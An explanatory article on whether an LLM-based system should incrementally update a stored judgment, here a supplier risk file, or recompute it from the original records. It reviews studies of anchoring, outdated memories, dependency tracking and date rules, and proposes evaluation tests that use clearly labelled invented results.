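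The main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck more closely to answers they could see. The model wasn't just copying, because when the researchers replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one on a simple task, it usually restored the correct answer.

Kumaran and colleagues also compared Gemma's confidence with the level implied by Bayes' rule. When there was no advice, seeing its own answer made the model 21 points too confident, although it had learned nothing new. With the answer hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the model was 30 points underconfident in that answer with the answer hidden and 9 points overconfident with it visible. The model gave too much weight to opposing advice, and seeing its earlier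 answer more than offset this.

The same could happen if June's report contains one alarming news story about the supplier. A model that sees only the story and a thin set of notes might overreact, and seeing the earlier "low risk" rating would temper its reaction. However, the rating would also do this if the story were the first sign of a real collapse. Better notes would be a safer way to keep the assessment stable. If the file shows that 297 of the last 300 deliveries arrived on time and that the company paid every invoice, the model can weigh that record against the story.

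A sensible default is therefore to give the model the facts and their sample sizes, hide the old rating, and ask for a new one. Ordinary code can then compare the two ratings and flag large changes. The case for hiding the rating is stronger if the system can also supply the original reports. None of these experiments tested this arrangement on a file whose original records were no longer available. Zeng and Zhang, for example, varied the number after removing the reasons, but they didn't test the reasons alone.

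Hiding the previous rating also works only if the rating is easy to separate from the rest. When Christian and Mazor's models wrote prompts for their fresh copies, they usually left out the person's gender but often revealed it with a pronoun. Similarly, a supplier file that stores "70%" in its own field can still reveal the verdict if the notes describe "this high-risk supplier".

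## Where updating does as well as starting again

In several direct comparisons, updating a stored assessment gave results about as good as making it again from the original records, often with fewer resources. This shows that updating can work, at least over a small number of updates. However, repeated rewriting did damage in the puzzle experiments, and in the intensive-care study, carrying the old estimate forward made the new one slightly worse.

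### Interest profiles at Meta

Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe how Meta infers the interests of Instagram and Facebook users. The system stores each interest as a short phrase, such as "painting" or "reality TV", and uses the phrases to choose what to recommend. Users can see and change some of the phrases.

To update a profile, a language model reads a selection of the person's recent activity and proposes interests, which the system merges with the old profile. The model doesn't reread the full history, but a separate program searches it for events that support each interest, such as videos on the subject. The program matches events to interests both by their content and by patterns in what people engage with. If too few events support an interest, the system drops it. If two interests depend on largely the same events, the system can treat them as duplicates.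 An interest that was once well supported can expire as its support decays.

CLEAR therefore requires an inferred interest to have support in the person's own records, even if it was in the last profile. The supplier file has no such requirement. The pump maker could add a similar one by linking "two unpaid invoices" to the March report and having a program check at each update that the report still supports the phrase.

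Such a check also makes mistakes. A language model judged only 77.2% of CLEAR's matches between events and interests to be relevant. Requiring three supporting events instead of none raised the share of the profile's interests that were correct from 69.9% to 77.4%, as judged against a reference profile written by a language model. But it also removed many good entries, cutting the share of reference interests in the profile from 46.2% to 28.7%.

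CLEAR stores users' corrections separately from the model's output, and the corrections take precedence until the user changes them. An interest that a user adds needs no supporting events. This separation matters because the history often supports the mistake. When 393 users reviewed 7,261 displayed interests, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected things they had watched without being interested in them. A model could infer such an interest again from the same history, even in a full recomputation. Likewise, if a buyer establishes that the supplier's invoices were disputed and not simply unpaid, that correction belongs in a field that the model can't rewrite.

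Guo and colleagues compared merging to regenerating the profile from the full history, on 1,000 users per method. They scored both methods against the same fixed list of interests. Precision is the share of the profile's interests that are on the list, recall is the share of the list that the profile includes, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full regeneration | 0.6375 | 0.1101 | 0.1819 |
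| Incremental merging | 0.6501 | 0.1135 | 0.1867 |

The difference is statistically significant but tiny. For someone with 100 interests on the list, these averages would mean a profile of about 17 interests, 11 of them correct, and the two methods would differ by about a third of one interest.

Both methods had low recall, missing almost nine-tenths of the listed interests. Some omissions may be deliberate, since the system limits the size of the profile and may leave out interests with little support. Still, the regenerated profile that merging matched was far from complete. The scores also can't show whether early mistakes survive. About a third of the entries were wrong with either method, and Guo and colleagues don't report whether the same wrong entries persisted from one update to the next. Nor do they say how many consecutive updates the test covered, and errors could not have accumulated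 if there was only one.

They estimate that incremental updating needs 35% fewer accelerators, the chips that run the models, than the setup it replaced. That setup already limited how much history the model read, so it may differ from the full regeneration in the table.

### A forecaster's running belief

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that answers yes-or-no questions about the future. The agent takes up to ten steps. At each step it can search the web or fetch data, and it rewrites a short record containing a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and any open questions.

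One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent started at 50% and lowered its forecast to 5% after reading that attempts to rename places usually fail. It raised the forecast to 65% when it learned that the US president had ordered the change and that Google Maps had followed. It kept that forecast for seven steps, then lowered it to 28% in its final answer because the site seemed to use fixed map images that someone would have to edit by hand. The site didn't make the change. A model can therefore move far from a stored probability, although the other four runs missed the detail about the maps and the average forecast was 57%.

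Murphy measures accuracy with the Brier Index. The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The index turns the average score into a scale on which higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score))

A perfect forecaster has an index of 100, while one who always says 50% has an average Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50. The table compares the agent's results with and without the written belief on about 400 questions.

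| Model | Index without the belief | Change with it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.002 |

The two Gemini models improved and GPT-5.4 showed no clear effect. Nearly all the improvement was on questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. Gemini-3.1-Pro's index rose by 5.34 points on these questions, which corresponds to a fall in the average Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025.

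Murphy doesn't know why the belief helped some models and not others. One clue is that Gemini-3.1-Pro's forecasts for the same market question varied much less between runs when it kept a belief. The prompt for these questions included the current market forecast, and without the belief the agent did worse than that forecast alone (78.87 against 81.5). Perhaps the belief was a useful anchor that kept the agent close to a good starting forecast as it read more, but this is a guess.

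Both versions of the agent could still read everything they had found, so these gains don't show that updating matches starting again. A smaller test on 100 new questions compared Gemini-3.1-Pro with the full history against a version that saw only the question, its latest belief and the latest result. On the 92 questions for which every run finished, the index was 72.72 with the full history and 75.12 without it. The difference of +2.40 has a 95% interval from −0.17 to 4.36, so it may not be a real gain, but a loss of much more than 0.2 points is unlikely. The full-history version also failed to submit an answer in 9 of 200 runs, compared with 1 of 200 for the other.

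The agent made all these updates within one session of at most ten steps, and took between one and eight minutes per question. It could also search again for anything it had left out of its record. The result is therefore encouraging for long research tasks, but it is weak evidence about a file that a model revises for months.

Murphy also tried to follow Bayes' rule more literally. A model rated, from 0 to 10, how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes (r₁) and if it were no (r₀). A program then updated the log-odds of "yes":

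new log-odds = old log-odds + α × log((r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5))

Setting α below 1 reduces the double counting of overlapping evidence. On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.73, worse than the 70.38 for the belief that the model rewrote freely, even though Murphy had chosen the best α for those same questions. Using an exact rule doesn't help much if the probabilities that go into it are poor.

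### Updating over days and weeks

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) is the closest match to the supplier file. It recorded what search services returned about 150 prediction-market questions every two days for two weeks, then replayed these records to the models so that every method had the same evidence. Each question had two to seven dates. The updating version received the new results, its previous forecast and reasons, and up to 18 short notes that it rewrote each time. The recomputing version received all the results so far but none of its earlier forecasts.

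| What Gemini 3.8 Flash saw | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average change in forecast between dates |
|---|---|---|
| New results, previous forecast and notes | 0.228 | 0.045 |
| New results and previous forecast | 0.232 | 0.049 |
| All results so far | 0.232 | 0.059 |
| New results only | 0.237 | 0.084 |

Updating with notes was about as accurate as rereading everything, and the difference of 0.004 could easily be due to chance. It used about half as many input tokens, 9.5 million compared with 19.5 million. Its forecasts were also steadier and more often moved in the same direction as the market.

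However, this was an easy test for updating. The version that discarded all earlier evidence scored only 0.009 worse than the one with notes, so the latest search must have contained most of what the model needed. Supplier reports are different, because December's report probably won't mention an invoice dispute from March.

Tao and colleagues also found a case in which notes seemed to preserve a mistake. Four models were forecasting whether Norway's central bank would raise interest rates in September. They kept stressing in their notes that inflation was easing, and all four lowered their probabilities while the market's rose. The bank raised rates. The case includes only models that kept notes, so it doesn't show whether rereading would have avoided the error.

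*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison with 12 models and 230 events. At each date, the model either researched the question from scratch or started with a notebook from the previous date. The notebook improved the Brier score for six models and worsened it for the other six. Some of the improvement came from fewer unusable answers rather than better judgment. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved from 0.554 to 0.546 with the notebook, but there was almost no difference when it gave a usable answer both with and without the notebook.

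If the notebooks had accumulated errors, models using them should have fallen further behind models without them over time. Each score adds up the errors over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2. Between the first and last thirds of an event, the average score improved from 0.670 to 0.606 without a notebook and from 0.671 to 0.612 with one, so the gap grew only from 0.001 to 0.006. But only 67 of the 230 events had a fourth date, so errors had little time to build up, and models with a notebook could still search the old news.

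Updating can also work when facts change. In *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026), agents received a fact in one session, a revision in a later one, and then a task that required the latest value. With a summary that a model rewrote after every session, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in 100% of customer-support and personal-assistant tasks and 70% of IT tasks. With the full transcripts, it succeeded in 95–100%. A system that looked up relevant passages from old sessions succeeded in only 35–70%, because it retrieved old and new values together without showing which was current. Rewriting helped by replacing the old value, although the sequences were only about five sessions long.

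### When updating saves money

Updating doesn't always cost less. In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) had two small models keep notes on hospital patients, then withdrew a pharmacy record as misfiled. The system either repaired only the affected notes, rebuilt all the notes, or kept no notes and reread the current records. The table shows how many of 20 patients' medication lists were exactly right afterwards.

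| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Average tokens per patient, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the affected notes | 17 | 16 | 7,375 |
| Rebuild all notes | 18 | 16 | 9,717 |
| Reread the records | 18 | 14 | 1,827 |

Repairing the notes was about as accurate as rebuilding them and took less work, but rereading the records took only a quarter as much work as repairing. The records were only a few hundred tokens long, so making notes on them took more work than reading them. When Chu lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens, making notes took less total work than rereading everything once the notes had been used 2 to 14 times. Part of that saving arose because the model's note-taking was cut short. Rereading only the documents relevant to the task still took the least work.

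If the pump maker's twelve monthly reports are a page or two each, cost is therefore a poor reason to update the file. The case for updating is stronger when the log is long, many people consult it, and little has changed. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, notebooks lowered the cost per forecast by 8–33% for the five commercial models (median 24%), and saved most when little new evidence had appeared.

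### What the successful systems have in common

CLEAR and Murphy's agent both store judgments together with evidence, in separate entries or fields instead of one continuous narrative. CLEAR's evidence is actual events in the person's history, while Murphy's agent keeps only a written summary of the evidence. CLEAR also lets unsupported entries expire. Murphy's agent has no such rule, but it can drop evidence whenever it rewrites its record. These features probably help, because a later update can check or remove one judgment without changing the others, but neither study compared updating with and without each feature.

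Storing a probability and the evidence for and against in separate fields is not enough by itself to make updating work as well as starting again. In their intensive-care study, Zeng and Zhang carried forward an assessment with those fields, and it still made the estimates slightly worse. However, their model was much smaller than Gemini-3.1-Pro and barely better than chance at the task, which may matter more than how it stored its assessment.

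Structured entries can also go out of date if nobody rechecks them. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) describes a system that stores scores for how well different models write code. When a new version of a model appears, the system can update its scores quickly by counting every task the old version solved as solved by the new one. This used 83% fewer output tokens on average than retesting everything, but it overstated the scores by 1.70 to 4.51 percentage points because the new versions failed some tasks the old ones had solved. Someone keeping a supplier file would make the same mistake by treating a successful inspection in January as proof that the factory was still sound in December.

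Merged summaries, described earlier, can also be updated without rewriting old text. *MemWeaver* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses them for profiles of people. When new data arrive, the model summarises only the new periods of a person's history, then rewrites the overall profile from all the period summaries. The paper reports that this closely matched a full rebuild with far less computation, and that the small initial gap shrank as the history grew.

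## Finding stored judgments that new facts have overturned

New evidence often makes a stored judgment false without referring to it. In an example from *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an assistant has noted that a user lives in Sydney, and the user says they have moved to San Francisco. The home city is easy to correct, but the assistant may also have stored restaurant suggestions and assumptions about the user's commute, which the user doesn't mention. The old suggestions will still turn up when the user asks where to eat, as the outdated preferences did in *TEPA*. The supplier file's warning about the single plant became outdated in the same way. *PACMI* proposes a way to trace such knock-on effects.

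Looking for contradictory wording doesn't help much. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a program that searched for opposing statements flagged only 18% of the sets of memories that contained a conflict.

### Noticing a change and acting on it

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios in which a later remark implicitly overturns an earlier one. In some, both remarks concern the same thing. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one area affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The researchers hid the two remarks in long conversation histories, some of 150,000 tokens, and asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all. The first was a direct question about whether the old belief still held. The second was phrased as if it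 did, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for a bike that the user "rides every day". The third was an everyday request that mentioned neither remark, such as a request for a weekly commute plan.

The table shows the percentage of correct responses, averaged over the two kinds of scenario.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Everyday request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
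| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| LightMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

The models in the first four rows had both remarks in their prompt, so access to the original records doesn't guarantee that a model will notice what has changed. Gemini-3.1-pro usually recognised an outdated belief when asked about it, but went along with most questions that presupposed it. A buyer who asks how much stock to hold "since the supplier has only one plant" could easily get an answer based on the old fact. Changes were also harder to spot when they had to carry over from one area to another. On direct questions, Gemini scored 92% when both remarks concerned the same thing and 69% when they didn't.

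Some of the required inferences are debatable. In one scenario, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot. This is supposed to show that the user has moved, but they might only be travelling.

LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems tested, usually retrieved the new evidence but didn't use it. Its searches found the new remark for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions. When they did, it still failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the false-premise ones. Earlier, when the new remark arrived, LightMem had looked up similar entries and found the old evidence in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update.

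CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, makes this decision during the update. A model lists what has changed, then uses a fixed scheme of life areas to look up stored entries on the same subject and on others that the change might affect. For each entry, it decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown. Later answers can rely only on active entries, and the system rejects questions that presuppose a stale one. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, though it was well behind Gemini-3.1-pro on everyday requests. Marking old beliefs as stale seems to help a model reject them more than it helps the model plan around the new situation.

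Later systems have done better on a modified version of the test. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the scenarios in which a change carries over, so that one agent leaves a team, the others change the shared situation, and the first agent returns. TRACE checks the returning agent's memories against everything that happened in its absence. With Gemini-3-flash it scored 88.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best simpler method. On a smaller set with a Qwen model, CUPMem scored 80.6% and TRACE 58.9%, but CUPMem used about two million tokens per case, four times as many as TRACE. TRACE brought no consistent benefit on another benchmark, where the new information explicitly replaced the old, so the extra checking is most useful for changes that nobody spells out.

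### When the old value wins anyway

Models can also choose an outdated value when the current one is in the prompt. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of lines that repeatedly assigned new values to one variable, then asked for its current value. They added unrelated lines to keep the lists the same length. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the value never changed. When the value did change, the model gave 333 wrong answers, of which 331 were old values of the right variable and two were values of something else on the list.

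Accuracy fell as the number of revisions grew. Of the 331 errors, 54 occurred with two old values on the list, 113 with four and 164 with eight. When the model was wrong, it tended to give the most recent old value, which accounted for 44% of the errors even with eight on the list. In a supplier file, the most likely mistake of this kind would be to report last month's figure as the current one.

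Stronger models handled more revisions. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 tests, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. A harder test used logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-release operations, each of which could depend on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although nine of Opus's failures occurred because it reached its output limit. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when given a snapshot of the final state instead of the log. A correct stored assessment can be much easier to use than the records behind it. For logs as regular as these, ordinary code could compute the snapshot exactly.

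The models hadn't lost the current value. When two small open models answered with an old value, the researchers could usually still read the current one from the models' internal activity with a simple classifier. They suggest that the values compete for the model's attention. In their simplified account, each value has a score s, and the odds of choosing the current value c over any of k old ones are

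exp(s_c / T) / [exp(s₁ / T) + … + exp(sₖ / T)]

where T is a constant. Suppose the current value beats any single old value by four to one. With one old value, the model chooses correctly 80% of the time. With eight, the odds are four to eight, and it chooses correctly only 33% of the time, although nothing about the current value has changed.

Where the old value appears also matters. In conversations about preferences, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value 14.8% of the time when a reminder of it, clearly labelled as historical, came well before the question, and 36.7% of the time when the same reminder came just before the question. Ending an update prompt with "previously rated high risk" therefore seems unwise. Repeating the current value just before the question raised the model's accuracy from 37.6% to 88.0%, but a program can do this only if it can already identify the current value.

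In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single outdated fact reduces accuracy. Two models answered 74 questions, each from four numbered statements, with an instruction that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. When the current fact appeared with three unrelated statements, both models answered every question correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated fact cut accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the larger and newer Qwen3-14B. In every new error, the model gave the outdated answer. However, the "current" facts were invented and often contradicted common knowledge. One, for example, was that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models may have given some outdated answers because they had learned them in training, which is less likely with a supplier's delivery record.

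### Tracking what depends on what

PACMI stores links between notes so that a program can find the judgments a change affects. A "supports" link connects evidence to a claim based on it, and a "used by" link connects the claim to a decision that relied on it. When new evidence arrives, a language model compares it with up to six similar notes and decides whether it updates, contradicts, repeats or refines each one, or has no bearing on it. Without deleting anything, the program marks the notes that the evidence updates or contradicts, then follows the links from those notes and marks everything they lead to.

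Here is how this would work for the supplier's second plant.

| Note in the supplier file | How the August report affects it | New state |
|---|---|---|
| All castings come from one plant | Directly | Superseded |
| A fire at that plant would stop supply | The first note supports it | Needs verification |
| Decision to hold eight weeks of stock | It used the fire warning | Historical only |
| The supplier disputes two invoices | No link | Active |

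When someone asks about the present, the system ranks active notes highest and notes that need verification slightly lower. When the question is about the past, it favours superseded and historical notes. PACMI flags the fire warning but doesn't reassess it, so another step has to go back to the evidence. That is possible only if the system kept the evidence, because, as *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) points out, a conclusion can be regenerated from its source but not the reverse. Someone should also tell the buyer about the stock decision, since relabelling the note won't stop the pump maker from holding eight weeks of castings.

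Wang, Liu and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each, one about the present, one with an outdated premise and one about the past. It got 3 of the 300 answers wrong, compared with 29 for the best alternative, and the whole difference came from the questions with outdated premises. Most of that benefit came from a separate check for such premises, without which PACMI got 50 of those 100 questions wrong. When PACMI marked only the directly affected notes, without following the links, total errors rose from 3 to 11, which was not quite statistically significant. Each case had only six old notes, so the answering model usually received the new evidence however the notes were labelled. A method that rewrote notes in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly, because it had overwritten the old values.

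The main limit is that the researchers supplied the links between the old notes, so PACMI didn't have to work out from the text that the fire warning depended on the single plant. Every case also had the same two-step chain, so the right labels followed automatically once the system had found the first note. Nobody knows how well the method works when a model infers the links and gets some wrong. If the link to the fire warning were missing, the warning would stay active, just as it would after an ordinary update. A designer could reduce this risk by having the model list the notes and reports behind each judgment when writing it. CUPMem instead has the model work out what a change might affect when the change arrives. A system could combine the two approaches, since one may catch dependencies the other misses.

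The idea goes back to truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979. These programs recorded the justification for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion if that justification failed, unless it had a second, independent one. PACMI instead flags a note if any of its support has changed, which may cause some unnecessary rechecking. The older programs also worked with formal statements, whereas PACMI needs a language model to judge whether two pieces of prose conflict.

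### Letting dates decide

When two notes give different values for the same fact, a program can choose the later one. This works well on clean data, where each new fact directly replaces an old one. In one such test in *TEPA*, a "latest wins" rule scored 0.890, the same as the paper's more elaborate system, while keeping every version scored 0.583.

In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) tested date rules on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The table gives percentages. Qwen2.5-14B, given the top five search results, generated the answers.

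| Method | Current fact ranked first | Correct answers, dates hidden | Correct answers, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all versions, rank by similarity | 46.4 | 55.8 | 95.9 |
| Keep all versions, move the newest match to the top | 92.5 | 32.9 | 95.7 |
| Overwrite the old version | 97.2 | 97.9 | 97.9 |

Moving the newest version to the top doubled the share of searches that ranked the current fact first, but the model's answers got worse. The old version was still in the prompt, and without dates the model couldn't tell which was current. Reversing the order of the results turned the drop into a gain. Another model, GLM-4.6, improved slightly with the newest version on top. Showing the dates solved most of the problem for both models, so a supplier file should have a date beside every note.

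Overwriting also requires the program to recognise that two notes are about the same fact. When later notes shortened names, a program that matched names exactly ranked the current fact first only 16.9% of the time. The same problem would arise if one report called a site "the Leeds foundry" and the next called it "plant 2".

*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) combines dates with a ranking of sources. A language model extracts claims from conversations between a user and a coding agent, and the system uses fixed rules to choose which to accept. Statements by the user, tool results and code changes rank highest, then documents, then the agent's guesses. A new value replaces the old one only if its source ranks at least as high. Otherwise the system stores the new value as disputed and doesn't show it to the model that answers.

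On simulated histories held out for a final test, a version of LEDGER that could fall back on the raw conversations answered 91.1% of questions correctly, compared with 83.3% for a model that read the whole history. In a longer simulation of 540 days, the whole-history model's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 70.5%, while LEDGER's stayed at about 90% or above. The simulations favour LEDGER, because the researchers wrote them and built LEDGER's ranking of sources into them. On an independent benchmark of chat histories, the best version of LEDGER and the whole-history model both scored 74.8%, though LEDGER used 1% as much text.

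### When the latest record is wrong

"Latest wins" can fail when old records arrive late. Suppose a May report shows that the supplier has repaired a faulty furnace, but the March inspection report describing the fault doesn't arrive until June. A program that goes by order of arrival would then record the furnace as faulty. When Murshed shuffled the order in which facts arrived but left their dates intact, overwriting ranked the current fact first only 47.2% of the time, down from 97.2%. Overwriting only when the incoming record had a later date restored the rate to 97.2%, but this method failed when the dates were wrong.

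Facts should be ordered by when they were true, which may differ from when someone reported them. Islam and colleagues note that LEDGER would date "we migrated last Tuesday" to the day of the message. A supplier file should store both dates, so that a late report about March can't override what the pump maker learned about May.

Temporary changes are another problem. A broken leg interrupts a cycling commute without necessarily ending it, but a rule that treats the latest state as permanent would remove the commute from the record. *STALE* tests whether a system accounts for the injury, but not whether it restores the commute once the leg has healed. If a strike stops the supplier's deliveries for two weeks, the model should suspend the file's judgment about punctuality and set a date to review it.

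Two statements can also conflict without either replacing the other. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes changes from corrections and from statements that are true in different contexts. If the supplier opens a second plant, it is still true that it had only one in April. If the April report was mistaken, the file's account of April has to change too. If a supplier is late with large castings but punctual with small ones, both notes should stay.

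The latest source may be unreliable. *MemTxn* (2026) limits its "latest wins" rule to cases where date order defines the valid version, and warns that the rule doesn't establish what is true. *MoM* (2026) tested pairs of reports that placed an object in two different locations, with nothing to show which was newer or more trustworthy, so choosing the last report would be right only by luck. A memory that recorded both locations, flagged the conflict and left it unresolved until a later check gave the right answer 97.9% of the time after that check, compared with 57.1% for one that just kept all the reports.

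Ranking sources helps only if the ranking is right. LEDGER lets a faulty tool result override an older statement by the user but doesn't let a correct new document do so. If a news story reports that the supplier is close to insolvency and the supplier's audited accounts indicate otherwise, the file should show both and mark the question as disputed until new accounts or a missed payment settle it.

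## How to test whether a pipeline preserves early mistakes

The studies above used particular models, prompts and records, so their results may not hold for the pump maker's pipeline. If the company has kept the evidence log for past cases, it can run four tests itself.

| Test | What the tester changes | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | Updating or full recomputation, on the same cases | The overall effect of updating on accuracy |
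| Planted errors | One statement in an early file | How long a mistake in the text survives |
| Changed verdict | Only the old rating | Anchoring on the rating |
| Changed order | Only the order of the reports | Extra weight on whatever came first or last |

### Measure ordinary disagreement first

All four tests compare one run of a model with another, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two full recomputations of the same case may disagree by chance. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), models judged the same chatbot answers three times. Qwen 3, the most consistent of them, gave the same verdict every time in only 61.3% of cases. By contrast, two small models in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) repeated their scores exactly for 97.3% and 92.3% of responses.

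Because the rate varies so much, the pump maker should first measure it by fully recomputing every test case twice with the model, prompt and settings it actually uses. If the two recomputations give different risk ratings for 20% of suppliers, and updated ratings differ from recomputed ones for 22%, updating has probably changed very little.

Much of the disagreement may come from the temperature setting. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a test of essay scoring, temperature accounted for 38–100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model. Lowering it made the models more consistent but no fairer, since it hardly changed how harsh they were on average. The more consistent model in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* agreed less with human ratings. As *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out, a judge that always prefers the first of two answers is perfectly consistent.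 A recomputed file can therefore be wrong even though it serves as the baseline, so the pump maker should use known outcomes where it has them.

### The paired comparison

For this test, the pump maker needs past cases with a known outcome, such as whether the supplier missed a critical delivery in the following quarter. For each case, the model builds one file by updating it monthly and another by recomputing it from scratch using the same reports, then makes a yes-or-no prediction from each.

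Pairing the results by case matters because some cases are much harder than others. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, tested seven models on 40 forecasting questions. Differences between the questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in final error, and differences between the models accounted for only 0.5%. If the pump maker tested updating on one set of suppliers and recomputation on another, differences between the suppliers could hide the effect of updating.

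Here are invented results for 200 suppliers.

| | Recomputed prediction right | Recomputed prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Updated prediction right | 118 | 14 |
| Updated prediction wrong | 30 | 38 |

In 30 cases, the updated prediction was wrong and the recomputed one was right. The reverse happened in 14 cases. In the other 156, both were right or both were wrong. Overall, 66% of updated predictions and 74% of recomputed ones were right.

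The sign test estimates how easily chance could produce this result. It ignores the 156 unchanged cases, because they don't favour either method. If updating did no net harm or good, each of the other 44 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With C(44, k) as the number of ways of choosing k cases out of 44, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14, in either direction, is

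p = 2 × [C(44, 0) + C(44, 1) + … + C(44, 14)] / 2⁴⁴ ≈ 0.023

Chance alone would produce such a split about 2.3% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that updating lowers accuracy in this pipeline. The estimated loss is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 14. A loss of 2 points might be acceptable if the system is cheaper to run, but a loss of 14 probably wouldn't be.

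Now suppose the second recomputation was worse than the first in 21 cases and better in 19, so 40 predictions changed without any updating. The uneven split between updating and recomputing is still evidence against updating, but the pump maker can't conclude that updating damaged those 30 particular files, since many of them may have changed by chance. To find the damaged ones, it would have to run both methods several times on each supplier.

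The sign test also assumes that the cases are independent. Two hundred suppliers give more information than 40 suppliers tested with five models each. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran five models on the same random sequences of events and found that the five runs on each sequence contained about as much information as 1.33 independent runs. Comparing two methods on the same sequence reduced this problem, but by their figures, 200 of these paired results would still be worth between 136 and 175 independent ones.

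A significant result doesn't reveal whether anchoring, error accumulation or staleness was responsible.

### Planting errors and counting survivors

To follow one mistake, the tester adds a false statement to an early file and runs the later updates as usual. In the supplier files, the tester could add "two unpaid invoices" to the January file when the reports mention none. A checker who doesn't know which files contain planted errors then looks for the statement in each version.

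The checker needs more categories than "present" and "absent". Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, followed the memory of a small agent in a simulated laboratory. The memory recorded that the agent was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty, but the update corrected only the location. The location error later came back. The claim about the pot lasted for several more updates, became vague and then disappeared, but the memory never recorded that the pot was empty. Choi and colleagues chose this run after seeing it, so it doesn't show how common such errors are, but it does show why a tester should check every version of the file and not only the last one.

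They also warn that a memory can lose errors just by discarding history. The tester should therefore also track a true statement of the same kind in each file. Full recomputation provides another control, because the evidence log doesn't contain the planted statement. If the statement still appears in a recomputed file, the model must have made the mistake itself.

The table gives invented results for 100 supplier files. The first three columns of figures add up to 100 in each row.

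| File | Error still present | Error corrected | Error missing without correction | True statement still present | Same error in a recomputed file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| March | 78 | 10 | 12 | 89 | 3 |
| June | 61 | 15 | 24 | 77 | 2 |
| December | 43 | 17 | 40 | 61 | 3 |

By December, 57 of the 100 errors are gone. The updates corrected 17 of them and dropped the other 40. They also dropped 39 of the true statements, so most of the decrease in errors comes from updates losing statements whether or not they are true. Only 3 of the recomputed files contain the error, so nearly all of the 43 remaining errors are there because the old file contained them.

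It helps to plant two kinds of error, some that a later report contradicts and others that no later report mentions. If a contradicted error survives, the model failed to use evidence it had. The later reports should also include some false rumours, because a pipeline that accepted every new claim would otherwise score well at removing planted errors. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) recommends testing both whether a memory accepts reliable corrections and whether it resists rumours and other statements that shouldn't replace what it holds.

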